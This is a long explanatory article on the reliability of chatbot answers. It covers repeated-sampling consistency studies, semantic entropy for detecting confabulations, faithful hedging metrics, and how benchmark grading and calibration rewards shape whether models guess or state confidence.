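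When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots answered 2025, the year of the women's team's latest European title, on some days and 2022 on others. On 4 August, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026, while most of the models gave correct figures. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a total of 14,526 that ran to 1 August, so its answer included one extra day. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, though Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, which had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

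Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the answers had the same confident tone whether they were right, out of date or about something that had not happened yet.

Random sampling explains only part of this variation. A chatbot may find different pages when it searches the web, its developer may replace the model, and the facts may change. A chatbot that never changed its answer about the prime minister would have been consistent but wrong after July. Full Fact's test shows what people would have read on different days, but to measure how far a model disagrees with itself, researchers need to ask the same model the same question repeatedly, with little time between attempts.

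### Ten verdicts on each hypothesis

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from 127 open-access articles in marketing and management journals was true or false. They sent the identical prompt ten times for each hypothesis and compared the answers with the published findings. They used GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025, neither of which was OpenAI's most capable model at the time.

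Average accuracy rose from 76.5% to 80%. The ten verdicts on each hypothesis fell into three patterns:

| Verdicts on one hypothesis | GPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-5 mini, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |

In 2025 the model changed its verdict on 13.2% of all the hypotheses. Cicek and colleagues stress that it made at least one error on more than a quarter of them, but that figure overstates the inconsistency because the model was wrong every time on about half of that group.

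A single verdict on one of those hypotheses was hardly more reliable than a coin toss. Given the overall accuracy of 80%, only about 54% of the verdicts in the mixed group can have been right. HealthDay (2026) quotes a news release in which Cicek said that several cases split evenly, with five verdicts of true and five of false.

The 80% figure also overstates the model's ability. On hypotheses the research had not supported, its accuracy was only 16.4%, because it tended to call everything true. Together, the two figures imply that at least 76% of the hypotheses had been supported, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored at least 76%. Published findings may be mistaken, as Cicek and colleagues acknowledge, but that doesn't affect the count of changed verdicts.

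How much the answers vary also depends on the model. *Jagged competencies* (2026) compares ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral over fifteen weeks of identical prompts on the same data and reports significant differences in reliability and consistency.

### Why one answer does not reveal the variation

A user who asks about the bridge once gets an equally firm answer whichever year the model gives, and even asking twice is a weak check. If the model gives 1931, 1932 and 1937 with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two independent answers match with a probability of 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so nearly half of the users who ask twice would see no conflict. Three answers all match about 24% of the time, and ten all match less than 1% of the time.

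The attempts also have to be independent. If the user repeats the question in the same conversation, the model's input includes its first answer, which may make the model more likely to repeat or abandon that answer. A new conversation avoids this, unless the chatbot carries over information from earlier ones.

A developer could remove the variation by having the software always pick the most probable next token. Nearly every user would then see 1931, and the chatbot would do well on a consistency test, but the model's probability for 1931 would still be about 0.6. Identical answers can therefore come from a software setting as well as from firm knowledge.

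Cicek and colleagues advise managers to repeat important prompts and compare the answers. A system can do the same automatically before it shows the user anything, as long as it can identify which answers agree.

### How semantic entropy works

The best-known method for this comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It is meant to detect what they call *confabulations*, claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed (the number that starts the software's random choices) can change the answer. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D.

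Simply comparing the text of the answers would exaggerate the disagreement, since "1931" and "The bridge opened in 1931" are different strings with the same meaning. Semantic entropy measures the spread of meanings in four steps:

1. The system samples several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. It groups the answers by meaning. A language model, or a smaller model built for the purpose, checks whether one answer *entails* another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. Two answers belong together only if each entails the other.
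3. It estimates the probability p of each group. The standard version uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers. A *discrete* version just uses each group's share of the samples, so it also works with models that don't expose their probabilities.
4. It computes the entropy of the groups: H = −Σ p ln p.

For the bridge, the discrete version gives

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

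where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Other splits of ten answers give these values:

| How ten answers split | Share of the top answer | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All ten agree | 1.0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 |
| All ten differ | 0.1 | 2.30 |

Unlike the top answer's share, entropy depends on how the other answers are distributed. In three of these rows the leading answer has a share of 0.6, but the entropy is lowest when the other four answers are all the same and highest when they are all different. This matters to users because a reply can easily name one alternative, while four different alternatives suggest that the model doesn't know.

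The score for a true-or-false question can never exceed 0.69 nats, because there are only two possible answers. If a developer flagged every question that scored above 0.8, the system would flag the bridge question but pass a hypothesis on which the model had split five to five. The score can rank answers, so developers can measure its AUROC. But it isn't a probability of being right, so they can't measure its calibration error until they convert it into a confidence between 0 and 1.

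A system meant to show users the disagreement should also keep the groups of answers. Few readers could use a figure like "0.90 nats", but the groups show that the main alternative to 1931 is 1932.

Longer replies need extra steps, because two good biographies of the same person may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues first split a paragraph into separate factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim could answer, and the original model answered each question three times. They computed the entropy over each question's three answers plus the original claim, then averaged the results across the claim's questions.

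### What the 2024 tests found

Farquhar and colleagues tested sentence-length answers from six models on five sets of questions, which makes 30 combinations. The questions covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and mathematical word problems. The models came from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families and had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The table compares semantic entropy with three other methods:

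| Method | What it measures | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of meanings across ten answers | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Probability the model gives to "True" when it compares its answer with alternatives | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Spread of token sequences, ignoring meaning | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A probe trained on answers marked right or wrong | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored roughly 0.1 higher than naive entropy, which suggests that grouping answers by meaning helped. Its average score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes. Using semantic entropy to decide which questions to decline also led to higher accuracy on the remaining questions than using the other methods.

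For longer text, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, then labelled 150 claims by hand. The discrete version separated true claims from false ones better than asking the model whether a claim was likely to be true, and better than an adapted form of P(True). When the system rejected uncertain claims, the discrete version kept its advantage until about 20% of claims had been rejected. This test was much smaller than the one on short answers.

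These results come from an early generation of models. P(True) improved with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues thought it might become more competitive for very capable models. The method's accuracy on a 2026 flagship model may therefore differ from 0.79, and its lead over other methods may not be the same.

### Getting a similar signal for less

Sampling ten times means generating ten answers and, with a reasoning model, ten reasoning traces. A provider can generate them in parallel, so the user's wait increases less than the provider's costs. Grouping the answers takes more computation, because checking every pair in both directions requires 90 comparisons. A system can avoid many of these by comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group.

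Checking long replies takes even more computation. The GPT-4 biographies contained about seven claims each. With two questions per claim and three new answers per question, checking a single paragraph would require about 42 additional answers, plus the work of extracting the claims and writing the questions.

A probe doesn't need repeated sampling, because it reads the model's activations while the model produces one answer. Embedding regression, the weakest method in the table, is a probe that Farquhar and colleagues fitted to the model's final activations on questions with known answers. It performed worse when the test questions came from a different dataset, which is a serious drawback in a chatbot because users ask about all kinds of subjects.

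A probe can also learn to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. The developer samples ten answers to each training question, computes their semantic entropy, and trains the probe to estimate it from the model's activations for one answer. Training these *semantic entropy probes* doesn't require anyone to mark answers right or wrong, and the model then has to generate only one answer to each new question. But the probe is likely to miss any error that the entropy score misses, because it was trained to predict that score.

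Another way to save money is to keep the samples and simplify the comparison. *SelfCheck-Eval* (2026) describes a module that pools the sampled answers with the reply under test and estimates how common each word is in the pool, counting words with very similar meanings together. Words that rarely appear in the other samples raise the reply's score. If the bridge answers consist of the year alone and the module treats the three years as different words, a reply of 1931 scores 0.56 and a reply of 1937 scores 1.54.

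This method scores the particular reply, whereas semantic entropy scores the question and gives 0.90 whichever year the user sees. A system using this method can therefore warn the user who received 1937 more strongly than the one who received 1931. But word counts ignore how the words combine. "The bridge did not open in 1931" shares most of its words with "The bridge opened in 1931" but means the opposite.

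### When the score reflects something other than doubt

Semantic entropy depends on the model that does the grouping. One of Farquhar and colleagues' examples asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. One sample gave 1998 and two gave 1 October 1998. A full date entails its year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. The entropy of those three samples is 0.64 nats, although no answer contradicts another. The difference might matter to a lawyer who needs the exact day to check a contract, but someone writing a short history needs only the year.

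Grouping answers by degree of similarity could reduce this problem. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a newer measure based on soft communities of answers. A measure that treated the two BSkyB answers as mostly alike could give a result between 0 and 0.64. The developer would still have to decide how similar two answers must be for their difference not to matter.

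An ambiguous question can also produce a high score, as Goloburda and colleagues' tests of uncertainty methods showed. Full Fact's football question, for example, doesn't specify the men's or the women's team. The men last won a major trophy in 1966. A model that answered 1966 five times and 2025 five times would score 0.69, and both answers would be defensible. If it answered 2022 five times and 2025 five times, it would get the same score, but half of its answers would be out of date. The first case calls for a reply that covers both teams and the second calls for a search, but a system that keeps only the score can't distinguish them.

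The opposite problem arises when a model always interprets a question the same way. Full Fact found that several models gave one broad answer, without the necessary caveats, to questions where the rules differ between the UK's four nations. If a model gave the same broad answer in all ten samples, its semantic entropy would be zero, and the user would have no warning that the rule might not apply where they live.

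### Errors the model makes every time

Repeated sampling cannot expose an error that appears in every sample. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they exclude from confabulation the cases where a model is consistently wrong because of bad training data or a systematic failure of reasoning. Their AUROC of 0.79 still counts every wrong answer, including those the method was not designed to catch, so they regard it as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They infer from the method's success that confabulations were a main category of error in the models they tested.

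In Cicek and colleagues' data, however, most wrong verdicts did not vary when the question was repeated. In 2025, GPT-5 mini was wrong in 20% of its verdicts, and about 70% of those errors (13.9 of the 20 percentage points) came from hypotheses it misjudged all ten times. Showing users only the unanimous verdicts would have raised accuracy from 80% to just 84%, and every remaining error would have had a semantic entropy of zero.

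The type of question probably explains much of this difference. A model that doesn't know a protein's function can invent many different ones, so its wrong answers vary. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, and a model biased toward answering "true" will give it repeatedly whenever the hypothesis is false. Semantic entropy therefore seems better suited to open questions about specific facts than to judging a claim the user supplies.

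The share of errors that repeated sampling can't reveal also grew between the two years. GPT-3.5 misjudged the same percentage of hypotheses all ten times as the newer model did, but those cases made up only about 59% of its wrong verdicts. The newer model gave inconsistent verdicts less often, but it didn't always get fewer hypotheses wrong all ten times. Two models and one narrow task are weak evidence of a trend, but they show how a model can become more consistent and more accurate while sampling detects a smaller share of its errors.

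This matters most where people would use agreement as a safety check. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes semantic entropy as a "safety gate" that can readily be used in clinical workflows. Such a gate could stop an answer that changes from sample to sample, but it would let through an outdated dose that the model had learned and gave every time. The article also recommends having the model compose its answers from pre-approved sources, which would address that error as long as someone keeps the sources current.

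Changing the question can reveal some repeated errors. If a system submits a hypothesis and then its opposite, and the model calls both true, that reveals a bias even if each verdict was unanimous. Asking a different model can also help if it doesn't share the mistake. For facts that change, looking them up is more dependable than either method. A model whose training data ended before July 2026 could name Starmer as prime minister in ten samples out of ten, and another model of the same age could give the same answer. Morris has called on AI companies to have their models check live, authoritative sources for such facts and disclose the sources they cite, so that readers can check an answer without asking again.

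## Whether a model's hedges match the spread of its answers

Repeated sampling measures how much a model's answers vary, but the user sees only the wording of one reply. Faithful uncertainty means that the reply sounds about as confident as the model's repeated answers are consistent. A model can meet this standard and still be wrong, so the standard is easier to reach than accuracy but also less valuable.

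### The faithfulness score

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned the idea into a score. They treat a reply as a list of assertions and measure two quantities for each one:

- *Intrinsic confidence* is one minus the share of further samples that contradict the assertion. They drew 20 samples for each question.
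- *Decisiveness* is the probability that a reader would give to the assertion being true, judging only from the wording. A judge model estimated it.

The score is one minus the average gap between them:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

For the bridge, four of the ten samples contradict 1931, so the confidence is 0.6. "The bridge opened in 1931" has a decisiveness of 1.0 and scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If readers take "The bridge probably opened in 1931" to mean a 65% chance, that reply scores 0.95. Too much hedging also lowers the score. A reply that conveys only a 20% chance of 1931 scores 0.6. If the model gives the same answer every time, adding "probably" to it reduces the score to 0.65.

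Because the score averages over assertions, a long reply can score well despite an unhedged guess. If a paragraph about the bridge gives nine facts on which all the samples agree, plus an unhedged "1931", it scores 1 − 0.4/10 = 0.96, slightly more than the properly hedged sentence. The 2024 tests cover only explicit hedges, so they provide little evidence about replies that express doubt by naming alternatives, such as "either 1931 or 1932".

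### Averaging over confidence levels

A plain average over many questions would score a model too highly if it is rarely uncertain. When a model never hedges, its average faithfulness equals its average confidence, so a model with an average confidence of 0.9 would score 0.9. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the replies into ten groups by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness in each group, and give every group equal weight. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG).

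A model that never hedges gets about 0.5 on this measure. Its decisiveness is always 1, so its faithfulness at any confidence v is just v, and the average of v from 0 to 1 is 0.5. More generally, if every answer has the same decisiveness d, then

cMFG = 1 − [d² + (1 − d)²] / 2

| How the model words its answers | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Every answer flat (d = 1.0) | 0.50 |
| "Probably" on every answer (d = 0.65) | 0.73 |
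| Every answer worded as an even bet (d = 0.5) | 0.75 |
| Decisiveness always equals confidence | 1.00 |

In their 2026 paper on hallucination, Yona and colleagues report that current models typically have cMFG scores between 0.5 and 0.7. They describe 0.5 as the score for wording that doesn't depend on confidence, but under the formula this is true only at the extremes of decisiveness. A model that put "probably" before every answer would score above the whole reported range, even though readers would learn nothing from the word. A cMFG score therefore needs a second figure, such as the correlation between decisiveness and confidence.

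In the 2024 comparison, the five Gemini and GPT models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt and did not hedge at all, even when their samples disagreed. When the prompt asked for hedges where the model was unsure, Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on PopQA, a set of questions often about obscure people and works, but only 0.59 on real Google queries. The correlation was weak even in the best cases. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and did not hedge others that varied between samples.

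These older scores are also rough because of how the judge rated decisiveness. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) compared several judges with human ratings of hedging phrases. The 2024 setup had a rank correlation of only 0.06 with the human ratings, while the paper's own setup reached 0.64. The finding that models didn't hedge unless asked is more reliable, because a judge can easily recognise an answer with no hedging.

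### Hallucination as a confident error

The 2026 paper by Yona and colleagues uses faithful uncertainty to redefine hallucination as a *confident* error, meaning false information that the model gives without qualification. Under this definition, a wrong answer with a suitable hedge is a hypothesis for the user to consider.

They argue that developers have made models more accurate mostly by teaching them more facts, and much less by improving their ability to tell what they know from what they don't. They conjecture that this ability may be inherently limited. If so, a model that has to avoid errors must also decline many questions it would have answered correctly.

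Their simulation, in which cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the right answers, used 25,000 artificial answers. They adjusted the confidence values until calibration was nearly perfect, so that only poor discrimination could cause the loss. For every 100 questions, the result works out as follows:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without abstention | 75 | 25 | 100 |
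| Answers the model still gives | 36 | 5 | 41 |
| Answers it withholds | 39 | 20 | 59 |

The 5% is a share of all the questions asked, so about 12% of the 41 answers that the user still receives are wrong. The loss of right answers falls below 5% only when the AUROC is 0.95 or higher, and Yona and colleagues found no method that reaches this level on questions requiring a lot of knowledge.

With faithful hedging, the system would give all 100 answers and mark the 59 doubtful ones. Yona and colleagues argue that this is feasible because it doesn't require access to the correct answer. If the model's intrinsic confidence in the answer 1931 is 0.6, its wording only has to convey a confidence of about 0.6. Users could then take a flat statement to mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, and a hedge to mean that it might not.

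The simulation also shows that hedging doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones any better than abstention does. About two-thirds of the 59 doubtful answers are right, so a reader who ignores them all loses the same 39 right answers as before, and a reader who accepts them all takes on 20 errors. Hedging leaves the decision to the reader, which helps if they can check the answer or if a likely answer is good enough. This is true for many everyday questions, but not when a nurse needs a dose immediately.

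### Errors that a faithful model still states flatly

Intrinsic confidence measures only how consistent a model's answers are with one another. If an out-of-date model wrongly names Keir Starmer as prime minister in every sample, without hedging, its faithfulness score is still a perfect 1.0.

Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes", but still count them as hallucinations and say that only better knowledge can remove them. How many errors faithful hedges would miss depends on the task. In Cicek and colleagues' true-or-false test, perfectly faithful hedges would have flagged at most 30% of GPT-5 mini's wrong verdicts, because the model repeated the rest all ten times. Such repeated errors should be less common on open questions about obscure facts.

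The same weakness affects another part of their proposal. They want a model to decide when to use a tool based on its uncertainty, searching the web only if its confidence is low. This would avoid many unnecessary searches, but a model that is sure of Starmer would never look him up. A fixed rule to always search for office-holders, prices and other facts that change seems safer, although Yona and colleagues regard such external rules as a poor substitute for self-awareness.

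Some researchers expect better probes to find a reliable signal of truth in a model's activations, which would let the model abstain while withholding far fewer correct answers. Yona and colleagues are sceptical because existing truth probes transfer badly to new data. They think the limit on detecting truth this way may be fundamental, but that remains a conjecture. They answer the objection that users prefer decisive answers by arguing that a hedge can be confined to the doubtful detail, such as one date or one line of code.

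Their feasibility argument shows only that the information exists within the system. Intrinsic confidence is a property of many samples, and a model writing a single reply doesn't have access to the others. Experiments are needed to determine whether it can still match its wording to that confidence.

### Reading hedges by the model's own usage

The faithfulness score depends on how people understand a phrase, so a model could score low even if it uses hedges consistently, for example by saying "perhaps" whenever its confidence is 0.9. That would mislead a new user, but a regular user or a piece of software could learn how much confidence the model's "perhaps" indicates. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this possibility in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*

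The researchers asked 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-32B, questions from 11 datasets and told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. For each hedge, they computed its *marker internal confidence*, the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences where the hedge appears. If a model wrote "probably" in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the marker internal confidence of "probably" would be 0.7. They also treated the absence of a hedge as a marker and left out markers that appeared fewer than ten times.

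A user could learn the model's scale only if each hedge kept roughly the same value from one subject to the next. Values computed on one part of a dataset predicted the confidence of sentences in another part fairly well, with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the values to a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error grew from 0.11 to 0.26.

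Part of the reason seems to be that a hedge's value changes with the difficulty of the task. For seven of the 13 models, the correlation between a hedge's value and the model's accuracy on the dataset was above 0.6. "Probably" thus tends to mean more confidence on easy questions than on hard ones, and a user who asks about many subjects can't tell which level applies.

Different hedges also need different values for the choice between them to be informative. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of a model's marker values was on average only 8% to 29% of their mean. At 20%, for example, a mean of 0.8 gives a standard deviation of 0.16. The differences between hedges are then no larger than the errors from applying the values to a new subject.

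For most models, the presence of a hedge carries some information, but the choice between "probably" and "possibly" carries much less. The order of the hedges was similar across datasets for 11 of the 13 models, with an average rank correlation of 0.68 or higher, but much of this agreement came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged ones, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it hardly changed for Qwen3-1.7B.

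The narrow spread of values may partly reflect how consistent the strongest models are. If nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's samples agree, the average confidence will be close to 1 whichever hedge it uses. Liu and Cohan note that the confidences in each task generally ranged from 0 to 1, but a few uncertain answers are enough to produce that range. The change in the hedges' meaning between subjects is harder to explain this way, especially for GPT-5.

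### Prompting for better hedges

Models seldom hedge unless asked, so the easiest remedy is a better prompt. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets. The models' average cMFG was between 0.36 and 0.54 without any request for hedges, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best simple request for each dataset, such as an instruction to express uncertainty. The exact wording of the request made little difference.

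They also tried methods designed to make confidence match accuracy, and some appeared to make the hedging much worse. One prompting method lowered GPT-4o mini's cMFG score on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21. But cMFG cannot fall below 0.25 if answers are spread over all ten confidence groups, however poor the wording. Some groups were probably empty, so the low scores may reflect the distribution of answers as much as the hedges.

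Their own method adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. The prompt tells the model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of suitable hedges. Another language model writes these prompts, and no training is involved. To see which part mattered, Liu and colleagues also tested prompts that only dealt with hedging language. The results on PopQA were as follows, with ranges where prompts by two different writer models gave different scores:

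| Model | Simple request | Hedging language only | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |

The full prompt worked best for every model, and accuracy stayed about the same. But prompts that never mentioned self-awareness produced at least half of each gain. No score was above 0.75, which a model could reach by wording every answer as equally likely to be right or wrong. The gains could therefore come from hedging more often as well as from hedging the right answers.

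Other evidence on this point is mixed. Human raters chose replies written with the full prompt over those written with the simple request 83% of the time. However, Liu and Cohan tried a similar prompt on four models and found that the values of different hedges moved closer together. For Llama 3.1 8B, their standard deviation fell from 29% of the mean to 13%. This would be expected if the prompt made the model hedge more uniformly, but it doesn't prove that the prompt did so. A direct test would measure how often the model hedges answers it gives in every sample.

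### Summarising the whole spread of answers

A reader can't learn from "probably", however perfectly chosen, that the main alternative to 1931 is 1932. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) propose that the reply summarise all the answers the model might have given. For the bridge, the reply could be "Most likely 1931, but it could be 1932 or, less likely, 1937."

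To score such summaries, they developed a metric called SelfReflect, which works like a fill-in-the-blank test:

1. Sample 50 answers to the question.
2. Sample another answer and hide one of its words.
3. Have a judge model predict the hidden word twice, once from the summary and once from the 50 answers.
4. Measure the difference between the two sets of predicted probabilities, then repeat the test with other words and answers and take the average.

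Lower scores are better. Suppose the hidden word is the year. Given all 50 answers, the judge should assign 1931 a probability of about 0.6 and 1932 about 0.3. Given only "The bridge opened in 1931", it will put nearly all the probability on 1931. The difference shows how much information the single answer left out.

Kirchhof and colleagues tested the SelfReflect metric by comparing complete summaries with versions that were accurate but omitted some possibilities or details. The metric gave the complete version the better score 94.2% of the time. A judge model that simply rated the summaries did so 47.9% of the time.

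They then compared four ways of replying, using 3,000 factual questions and 16 models. Three of the larger models got these scores, multiplied by 1,000:

| Model | Single answer | Asked to list all possibilities | Reasons first, then summarises | Summarises ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 |

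Differences in score are hard to interpret on this scale, but the ranking is clear. Summaries based on real samples scored best, and in one comparison about as well as summaries written by people. Summaries that these models wrote without samples scored worse than a single flat answer. Four models trained for reasoning had the same problem.

The results for Qwen2.5 72B show why. Its samples all gave the same answer on 54% of the questions, but when it reasoned first and then summarised, it still offered alternatives on two-thirds of those (36% of all questions). Its single answers had the opposite fault, giving only one option on the 46% of questions where the samples differed.

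This counts against the idea that a model can easily report its own state. When asked in one pass, these models listed answers that seemed possible, but often not the ones they would give. A system could still produce a faithful report by sampling answers first, though generation would take a little over twice as long (3.65 seconds instead of 1.56). The experiments used prompts with models from 2024 and 2025, so fine-tuning might teach a model to do better in one pass.

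Summaries based on samples also contained the correct answer more often than single answers did (76.0% compared with 71.3%). Naming more options improves the chance of including the right one, but the summaries written after reasoning were longer than the sample-based ones and included it less often (74.1%). SelfReflect doesn't penalise length, and a reply that listed all 50 samples would probably score very well, so developers would have to limit length separately.

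### How a cutoff can create over-hedging

Figures such as 36% and 46% depend on how researchers define uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues counted a set of samples as uncertain if it contained different answers. Under that rule, an unhedged reply could count as overconfident even if 49 of the 50 samples agreed with it, which would make the gap between decisiveness and confidence only 0.02.

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared the confidence that five small Qwen2.5 models stated on factual questions and maths problems with the agreement among ten sampled answers. They rescaled both signals to fit the share of answers that were right, then divided each into high and low at 0.5. They counted low stated confidence with high agreement as excessive hedging, and the reverse as false certainty.

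Among 831 questions, this gave 90 cases of excessive hedging and only 9 of false certainty, which suggests that the models hedge far too much. But in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the rescaled stated confidence never went above 0.5. False certainty was therefore impossible in those combinations, however the model had worded its answers. A few invented examples show how the cutoff distorts the count:

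| Stated confidence | Agreement among samples | Gap | Verdict with a cutoff at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.04 | Excessive hedging |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 | No mismatch |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 | No mismatch |

When Ghosh and colleagues used the size of the gap instead, the apparent over-hedging disappeared. Stated confidence minus agreement averaged −0.006, with a standard deviation of 0.114. But rescaling both signals to the same accuracy pulls their averages together whatever the models said, so this result doesn't show that the models' original statements were faithful. Before rescaling, the models had given a confidence of at least 90 out of 100 in 13,121 of 15,000 replies.

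The models' stated confidence also depended on how they were asked. Ghosh and colleagues asked for a number, for one of five labels such as "fairly confident", or for a choice between answering and passing. The three results barely agreed, with rank correlations of 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07. In the third version, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass scored zero, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of at least 90%. With a 90% chance of being right, answering would have gained them 0.7 points on average.

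Agreement among samples was more informative than stated confidence. On the 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had every measurement, agreement had about twice the resolution, or ability to sort answers by accuracy (0.064 compared with 0.032), and a better Brier score, although its calibration error was also about twice as large (0.070 compared with 0.037). This supports using sampling as the reference for faithful hedging, at least for small models. The study covers one model family with up to 7 billion parameters, and the 842 questions came from only ten of its 30 combinations of model and task.

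## Training a model to state its confidence

Prompting a model to hedge doesn't change what it learned in training, and much of that training rewards confident guessing. Researchers have tried to change this by introducing new grading rules, rewarding accurate confidence, and fine-tuning models on hedged answers. OpenAI has also tried having a model write a separate report after its answer.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

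Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that guessing raises a model's expected score on such a test, because a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns none.

In one example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in the autumn. Under ordinary grading, a random date earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than the zero points for "I don't know".

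Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks. Nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies on a ten-point scale, but its rubric may score "I don't know" lower than a fair reply that contains a false claim. So if two models know the same facts, the one that always guesses will score higher than the one that admits when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues doubt that more hallucination tests will change much while the main benchmarks stay the same.

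The argument is theoretical. It explains why a model trained to maximise its score would guess, but not how much of the overconfidence in current models comes from grading.

Training often uses the same scoring. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For reasoning models, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

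### Stating a penalty for errors

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold t to the instructions of existing benchmarks. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that answers with a probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so the model should answer when its confidence is above the threshold and abstain when it is below. The model that is 60% sure the bridge opened in 1931 would face these scores:

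| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The paper itself gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but by its own formula the penalty is 3.

Some school exams deduct points for wrong answers and tell students so. Kalai and colleagues think that benchmarks should also state the penalty. If a benchmark hides the penalty, its size determines whether a cautious model or a bold one scores higher, and developers would argue about which penalty is fair. If the instructions state the confidence threshold for answering, a single model can do best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers.

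A model may still fail to follow the rule, as small models did in Ghosh, Kumar and Garg's answer-or-pass test, which used the same scoring with t = 2/3. The rule also gives the model no reason to mention 1932 as an alternative. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that grading answers as right, wrong or "I don't know" leaves out hedges and clarifying questions.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, keep the model answering and reward it for stating an accurate confidence. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

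reward = c − (q − c)²

The second term is the squared error used in the Brier score. At 0.9 confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81.

To see why accurate reporting is best, suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

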